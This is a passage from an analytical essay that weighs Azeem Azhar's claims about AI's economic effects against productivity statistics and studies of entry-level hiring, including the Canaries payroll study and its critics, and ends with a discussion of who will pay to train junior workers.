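Azhar compares revenue per employee to show what the third stage might be worth. He gave Krugman rough figures of $400,000 for a firm like McKinsey, $2 million to $2.5 million for Meta or Google, $7 million for the AI company Mercor and nearly $10 million for Anthropic.

Krugman objected that revenue per employee ignores capital. New Jersey's oil refineries have enormous revenue per employee because they are huge installations with hardly any workers. Azhar answered that Anthropic had raised tens of billions of dollars, not hundreds of billions, and had reached a profitable quarter early, while Chinese companies were building models nearly as good with much less money. He conceded that he didn't know how much of Anthropic's capital went into developing its next model, and found it even harder to say how the business could last if each model cost ten times as much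 as the previous one and was obsolete within a couple of years.

The money Anthropic has raised is a poor measure of the capital it uses, because it rents most of its data centres from cloud companies. The hundreds of billions of dollars it has promised to spend on computing are a better measure. Anthropic also made an operating loss in the first half of 2026, despite very high revenue per employee.

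Payments to suppliers also distort the comparison. If Anthropic pays half its revenue to cloud companies, it keeps $5 million per employee. The experts Mercor supplies to AI labs are mostly contractors, so they add to its revenue but aren't counted as employees. The AI companies would probably still be well ahead of McKinsey after such corrections. But they sell AI during a boom in demand, so we can't infer from their figures what an insurer or a hospital would gain by using it.

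### What the national figures show

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). That is a rise of about 0.9% in the quarter itself. Over the year to the third quarter, growth was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth in the previous three quarters must therefore have averaged about 1.6% at an annual rate.

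Syverson estimates that productivity has grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5% in the 2010s. If the improvement lasted ten years, it would make GDP per person about 7% higher than otherwise. But the faster growth began before ChatGPT came out, when AI investment was still small, and coincided with a rise in business formation and job changes after the pandemic. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, also concludes that the pickup probably has older causes and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. The latest annual figure fits that view, because productivity grew no faster than it had since 2022 even though the annualized rate of customer spending on AI roughly quadrupled in a year.

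Brynjolfsson is more hopeful. Early in 2026 he estimated that productivity had recently grown by about 2.7%, and argued that the economy was leaving the investment phase of the J-curve for a "harvest phase". An Economist article, republished in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, put productivity growth in 2025 at only about 1.9%. It also cites Jason Furman of Harvard, who attributes about nine-tenths of GDP growth between January and June 2025 to data centres and related investment. A new data centre adds to output even if nobody uses it well, so on Furman's figures much of the growth could have come from building AI rather than using it. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in the data on jobs, productivity or inflation. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he said there might or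 might not be a J-curve.

Labour productivity can also rise without better technology, for example when each worker has more equipment. Total factor productivity removes that effect by comparing output with labour and capital together. According to a May article in Fortune (2026), it has barely grown since a surge after the pandemic, and the two measures also diverged in the 1990s. Syverson disagrees, saying that total factor productivity shows the same pattern as labour productivity. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that the apparent boom disappears once it adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment.

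If AI were driving productivity growth, the industries that use it most should have improved most. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. The sector includes companies that sell AI as well as heavy users of it, so booming sales could account for part of the rise. Syverson compared AI use with the change in each sector's contribution to national productivity growth. He found a positive relationship, but it was weak enough to be due to chance. It more than doubles if he leaves out retail, which improved a lot with little AI, though he warns against dropping a case because it doesn't fit.

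Azhar's simplest defence, which doesn't depend on a J-curve, is that AI spending is still small relative to the economy. American customers spent $60 billion on AI in the year to May 2026. Even if every dollar had produced three dollars of extra output, an excellent return, the total would be less than 0.6% of GDP. Productivity can move by more than that in a single quarter. The national figures therefore rule out a very large effect so far, but they can't yet show whether the return has been good or zero.

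### When "too early" stops being an answer

Azhar said on The Intangible Economy that if the J-curve is right, many companies should report no results at scale while continuing to invest. Many are doing this, but they would do the same if they were only copying their competitors. Syverson found that earlier technologies could depress measured productivity for well over a decade, and concludes that slow growth now doesn't prove AI has failed. By the same reasoning, slow growth isn't evidence that AI is working, and without a deadline the J-curve could be used to explain any disappointing result.

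To his credit, Azhar has set deadlines. In November 2025 he called 2026 a "critical check-in". He said AI would be "well off the pace" if the industry was still relying on a few case studies, such as JPMorgan and BNY, rather than good news from many large American companies. The evidence so far is mixed. Well over 100 S&P 500 companies cite a measurable result, but the New York finance firms had no results to show, and Azhar told Krugman in June that the gains weren't yet in the numbers.

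Azhar sets a stricter test in *AI's productivity paradox*. He would be disappointed if AI failed to raise labour productivity by 2% by the end of 2027, the fifth year counting from January 2023. If he means that output per hour should be 2% higher in total, the target is easy. Growth of 2.2% a year instead of 1.5% adds about 3.5% over five years, and AI would need to account for only about three-fifths of that. If he means two extra percentage points *a year*, growth would have to reach about 3.5% a year, and AI is far behind. He chose 2% because it was above most forecasts, which fits the harder target better.

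Azhar is less careful on his website, where he writes that every general-purpose technology looks overhyped in year three and transformative by year ten. This contradicts his own statement that electricity took about 30 years to affect the economy and the personal computer about 15.

In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues ask what sort of technology AI is. In the title of an earlier paper, they asked whether it was a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. A light bulb here means an invention that raises growth only until everyone has it, whereas Azhar uses the term for the first step towards something bigger. A dynamo keeps improving and prompts further inventions, and a microscope makes research more productive. Baily and colleagues find suggestive evidence that generative AI is both a dynamo and a microscope, and expect a noteworthy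 rise in productivity. If they are right about research, some gains could come from new drugs and materials even while most offices remain congested.

They also leave open whether firms will reorganise enough. With earlier kinds of AI, adoption was concentrated in firms that had been digital from the start and had less to change. Earlier machine learning may also already contribute to current growth. As its effect fades, generative AI would have to replace it just to keep growth at the same rate. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) is more pessimistic and argues that AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. If so, redesigning the firm would help less than it did in Ford's factory.

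Company data could test Azhar's explanation better than national statistics can. Among firms that bought similar amounts of AI in 2023 and 2024, economists could compare those that reorganised with those that didn't. If he is right, the firms that reorganised should have fallen behind for a while and then pulled ahead. If the two groups still look the same several years later, that would count strongly against his explanation, even if it is too early to judge it from the economy as a whole.

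Brynjolfsson has bet the economist Robert Gordon that American productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029, as described in The Geek Way's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. He could win even if AI contributed very little, because the bet covers growth from any cause.

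## Entry-level hiring and the future of work

Brynjolfsson expects AI to raise productivity, but he also led the best-known study of whether it is already reducing young people's employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) ask whether young workers are an early warning of AI's effect on jobs, as canaries once were of gas in mines. Azhar devoted a podcast episode, *AI is eating into entry-level jobs*, to the study on 5 September 2025, soon after its first version came out. In the episode notes, he calls the study the most important tech paper of recent weeks.

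### The Canaries study

The economists used monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll company in America. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021, which gave them between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time workers a month, at least 250,000 of them aged 22 to 25. The government's monthly household survey covers only about 50,000 employed people of all ages, so it provides little information about a group as small as young programmers.

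The economists sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, the extent to which AI could do or assist with an occupation's tasks. Proofreaders, translators and programmers are among the most exposed, and truck mechanics and power-line installers among the least. High exposure doesn't mean jobs will disappear, so the economists checked whether employment in the exposed occupations had changed.

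Between late 2022 and September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6%, while employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same groups grew by more than 8%. The main estimate was a 16% relative fall in employment for young workers in exposed occupations. It compared occupations within the same firm in the same month, so that firm-wide cuts wouldn't distort the result. In the version Azhar discussed, which used data to July, the estimate was 13%.

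The study also distinguishes between handing tasks to AI and working on them with AI, using Anthropic's classification of conversations with its model Claude. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, but not in those where AI mostly assisted. This is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office hiring would probably have affected both kinds of occupation.

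Salaries hardly changed. Azhar's episode covered why firms don't pay juniors less. Employers are often reluctant to cut pay, and leaving a vacancy unfilled is easier than cutting pay or firing someone. The payroll data also leave out bonuses and shares, so some changes in pay could be hidden.

### A wider gap, and more doubt about its size

In the August 2026 revision, with data to June, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) put the gap at 19%. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. The earlier estimates of 13% and 16% came from comparisons within firms, so the rise to 19% exaggerates how quickly the gap grew. By the new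 measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025.

Few of these young people lost a job. Since 2022 they have become less likely to leave or lose one, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. The gap therefore comes from employers hiring fewer of them. Growth in other occupations made up for most of the loss, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%. The economists found no sign of economy-wide job losses.

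The revision also weakens the case in two ways. First, the within-firm comparison behind the 2025 headline figure still points to a decline, but the result now depends more on how the economists set up the calculation, according to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). Second, the gap is much smaller in a large national survey. From 2022 to 2024 it was 2.2 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. Revisions to the survey's population weights explain part of the discrepancy. But ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm, so the 19% figure may not apply to the whole country.

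### Other reasons for weak junior hiring

Interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and many jobs exposed to AI had become remote. Any of these could have hurt young office workers even without AI. The 2026 revision adjusts for several such factors when comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed.

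| Adjustment | Shortfall in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| Interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap, because the occupations most sensitive to rates include construction jobs, which have little exposure to AI. The gap also kept growing after rates peaked. But the adjustment relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, so it may miss some of what happened in 2022.

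Over-hiring explains the earlier part of the decline. Early in the pandemic, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, which was roughly undone by November 2022. The other 17 points took relative employment below its pre-boom level. Excluding technology firms and computer jobs changes the results little.

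But AI probably didn't cause all of the later fall either. In a February reply to critics, Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reported that with the fullest set of controls, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably explained at least part of the fall before then. This is plausible, since few firms could have handed much junior work to the chatbots of early 2023.

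Economists still disagree about whether remote work explains the decline in junior hiring better than AI does. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler of the London School of Economics offer it as the better explanation in *The Broken Ladder*, as British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* describes. Beginners are presumably harder to train from a distance, so a firm whose staff work from home has less reason to hire them. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a decline. Lambert and Schindler had used online profiles and job advertisements, and defined juniors by the seniority of their role rather than by age.

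Adjusting for education reduces the gap most, but this adjustment is also the hardest to interpret. If the pandemic left graduates less prepared, education is a rival explanation, and the adjusted figure is better. But AI is good at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, so education may be the reason AI affects these jobs. In that case, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. With all three adjustments, the margin of error runs from a shortfall of about 19 points to a gain of about 3. Chandar's July 2026 slides, *AI and Labor Market Trends*, label the findings "Correlations, not causal".

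### Managers who act on what they expect

By November 2025 Azhar had changed his explanation. In his notes to an interview with Ben Zweig of Revelio Labs, which tracks hiring through millions of online career profiles, Azhar wrote that it "isn't quite right" to blame AI for already automating junior work. He thought managers were hiring fewer juniors because of what they expected AI to do.

This fits the evidence on profits. If most firms can't yet find much benefit from AI, it seems unlikely that AI is already doing the work of so many juniors. But a manager who expects it to do so next year has a good reason not to hire a trainee now. A commentary in Fortune (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of chief executives planned to freeze or cut hiring for the rest of 2026, and explains this as waiting for returns on AI. Such a freeze would hurt young people most, even if it weren't aimed at them,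 because they can't get a first job unless someone is hiring.

Payroll records can't easily show whether AI has already replaced junior workers or managers only expect it to, since an unfilled vacancy looks the same either way. The split between automating and assisting uses fits both explanations, because managers would also expect AI to take over the tasks that people already hand to it. But if managers were simply too optimistic about AI, unfinished work should pile up and junior hiring should recover. The gap has instead kept widening since Azhar's interview, perhaps because managers haven't been disappointed yet or because AI has improved enough to prove them right.

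### Firms that buy AI and hire more people

In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) matched the payments that 21,559 American firms made to AI vendors with Revelio's staff records. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Over the next two years, the third of adopters that spent most per employee had 10.2% more staff, and 12% more entry-level staff, than similar firms that had not yet adopted AI. The other two-thirds showed no clear change. These results are evidence against AI already replacing juniors on a large scale, because if it were, the firms that use it most should employ fewer of them.

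This supports Azhar's point about expectations, though it doesn't prove that AI creates jobs. A startup that has just raised money may buy AI and hire graduates in the same month, and the comparison with later adopters can't fully rule this out. The gains were also concentrated in the information sector, which includes many software companies. Simon is chief economist at Zweig's company, and the other two authors work for Ramp, the payments company that supplied the spending data.

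Other studies have reached different results, partly because they define adoption differently. *AI and Labor Markets* (Chandar, 2025) describes a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger that also used Revelio's data but identified adopters from their job advertisements. That study found that junior employment fell at those firms. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether their employers encouraged them to use AI, and found no difference in entry-level hiring between adopters and other firms. The same workforce data can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about American firms, and neither conclusion alone should count for much until economists agree on how to define an adopter.

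Some junior jobs may also have moved to firms with fewer than ten employees, few of which are in ADP's sample. Axios' *Small businesses that adopt AI hire more workers* (2026) reports that small clients of the payroll company Gusto hired more people after adopting AI, while clients with ten or more employees showed no change. The result covers only clients who answered a survey, and early adopters may differ from other firms in ways that Gusto can't observe.

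The national figures are inconclusive. According to *The AI Economy Is Booming, but Who's Actually Creating Value?* (Solis, 2026), Yale's Budget Lab still sees no clear effect of AI on American employment or unemployment. Fortune's *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026) reports that American employers unexpectedly cut 23,000 jobs in July 2026, but that is a tiny change in a workforce of well over 100 million and could have many causes.

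### Why Azhar expects reorganisation

Azhar expects AI to reorganise work on a huge scale without causing mass unemployment. In *The Future of Work*, he writes that every industrial revolution led to a larger economy with more work to do, and that AI will differ only in its speed. He wants firms to break jobs into tasks, decide which tasks need human judgment, and keep rearranging them as AI improves. In his view, unemployment comes from firms that fail to adapt. He points out that Amazon and the online grocer Ocado hired more people as they automated.

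Amazon and Ocado are weak evidence about the whole economy. A retailer that automates well can take customers from its competitors, and its new warehouse jobs may replace jobs in shops that closed. The heavy AI spenders in the Ramp study could also be growing at their competitors' expense, so junior employment could rise at those firms while falling overall.

His forecast depends partly on demand. If AI halves the labour needed to write a contract, and the price also halves, clients have to buy twice as many contracts to keep the same number of lawyers busy. Economists describe this response with the elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut in price. If prices fall in line with the labour needed, and *a* is the fraction of labour still needed per contract, then employment changes to

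*a*^(1 − ε) times its old level.

With *a* at 0.5, an elasticity of 1.5 raises employment by about 41%, and an elasticity of 0.5 lowers it by about 29%. Software may be closer to the first case, since most firms want many programs they can't afford. Tax returns are closer to the second, because people file one a year whatever the price. If firms keep the savings as profit, prices don't fall and this mechanism doesn't work.

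New kinds of work would also have to appear. According to Chandar's slides, 60% of employment is in work that did not exist in 1940. That change took more than 80 years, and many of the people who lost the old jobs never got the new ones. The pattern would not continue if AI could learn a new task as quickly as a person.

Finally, people would have to move from producing things to judging what is worth producing and whether AI has done it properly. The payroll data provide some support for this. Employment of workers over 40 has grown faster in occupations where AI mostly assists, and experienced workers have done better in jobs that depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. But lawyers learn to judge contracts partly by drafting a lot of them. If firms stop hiring people to draft contracts, they will eventually run short of people who can judge them. The fall in junior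 hiring would therefore reduce the supply of experienced workers on which Azhar's forecast depends.

### The case for larger losses

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds that he would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for the losses. It also quotes the economist Anton Korinek, who thinks that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at nearly any mental work) would not eventually benefit workers as the Industrial Revolution did.

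The argument is that earlier machines replaced only some human abilities. Farm workers replaced by tractors could still do factory and office jobs. An AI that matches human abilities in general could also do the new jobs, and employers would use it whenever it was cheaper. Demand for goods could then grow enormously without increasing demand for workers.

Azhar can't easily reject this, because he argues elsewhere that people underestimate technologies whose costs fall exponentially. We can learn little from past industrial revolutions about a technology that can also do the replacement jobs. His better reply is that firms change slowly, which gives workers time to adjust. But a manager can stop hiring graduates at once, while creating new kinds of jobs for them may take years. Even if Azhar is right about the long run, several years of graduates could miss out on entry-level jobs.

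So far the losses are well behind Amodei's forecast. As a rough comparison, young people's employment in the two most exposed groups fell by 11% in the 43 months to June 2026, or about 3% a year. To reach half its 2022 level by May 2030, it would have to fall by about 14% a year after June 2026, more than four times as fast. Amodei argues, however, that the effect will speed up as AI improves.

### Who trains the juniors?

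In his 2021 book, published more than a year before ChatGPT, Azhar called for workers to have more security, more bargaining power and better training. These are sensible answers to insecure work and sudden layoffs, but they fit the present problem less well because most of the young people affected have not lost a job. Unemployment insurance often depends on having worked, and unions mainly represent people who already have jobs. Stronger protection against dismissal might make a nervous manager less willing to hire a beginner.

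Training is closer to what is needed, but more classroom teaching would mostly add the written, standardised knowledge that AI already handles well. Juniors need practice on real work, with someone experienced to correct them. Until now, they have usually got this practice by doing simple tasks that an employer was willing to pay for.

Suppose a firm pays a junior analyst $60,000 a year for work worth $65,000. It makes a small profit, and the analyst learns the trade at no extra cost. If AI can now do $25,000 of that work for almost nothing, the analyst's remaining work is worth $40,000, and the firm loses $20,000 a year by hiring her. Over three years, the firm invests $60,000 in her training, and a competitor can then hire her away by offering a slightly higher salary. Each firm would rather hire experienced analysts than train them, but if none of them train analysts, there will soon be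 too few to hire.

Azhar's advice to companies doesn't solve this. He tells leaders to invest in organisational learning as aggressively as in technology, and to ask what they can now do that was impossible before instead of how many people they can cut. A company that follows this advice may well keep hiring juniors, as the heavy spenders in the Ramp study did, but it still bears the whole cost of training people who may leave. The advice to new graduates in his interview with Zweig can help one graduate get ahead of another but doesn't create more junior jobs.

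A remedy that matched the harm would spread the cost of training across the employers who benefit from it. Governments could subsidise apprenticeships in exposed occupations, or charge every firm in an industry a levy and give the money to those that hire beginners. This would also help if Azhar is right that the problem is mostly expectations, because it would pay firms to keep hiring while they find out what AI can do. But it would waste some money on firms that would have hired anyway and, if Amodei is right, train people for senior jobs that AI will also take.
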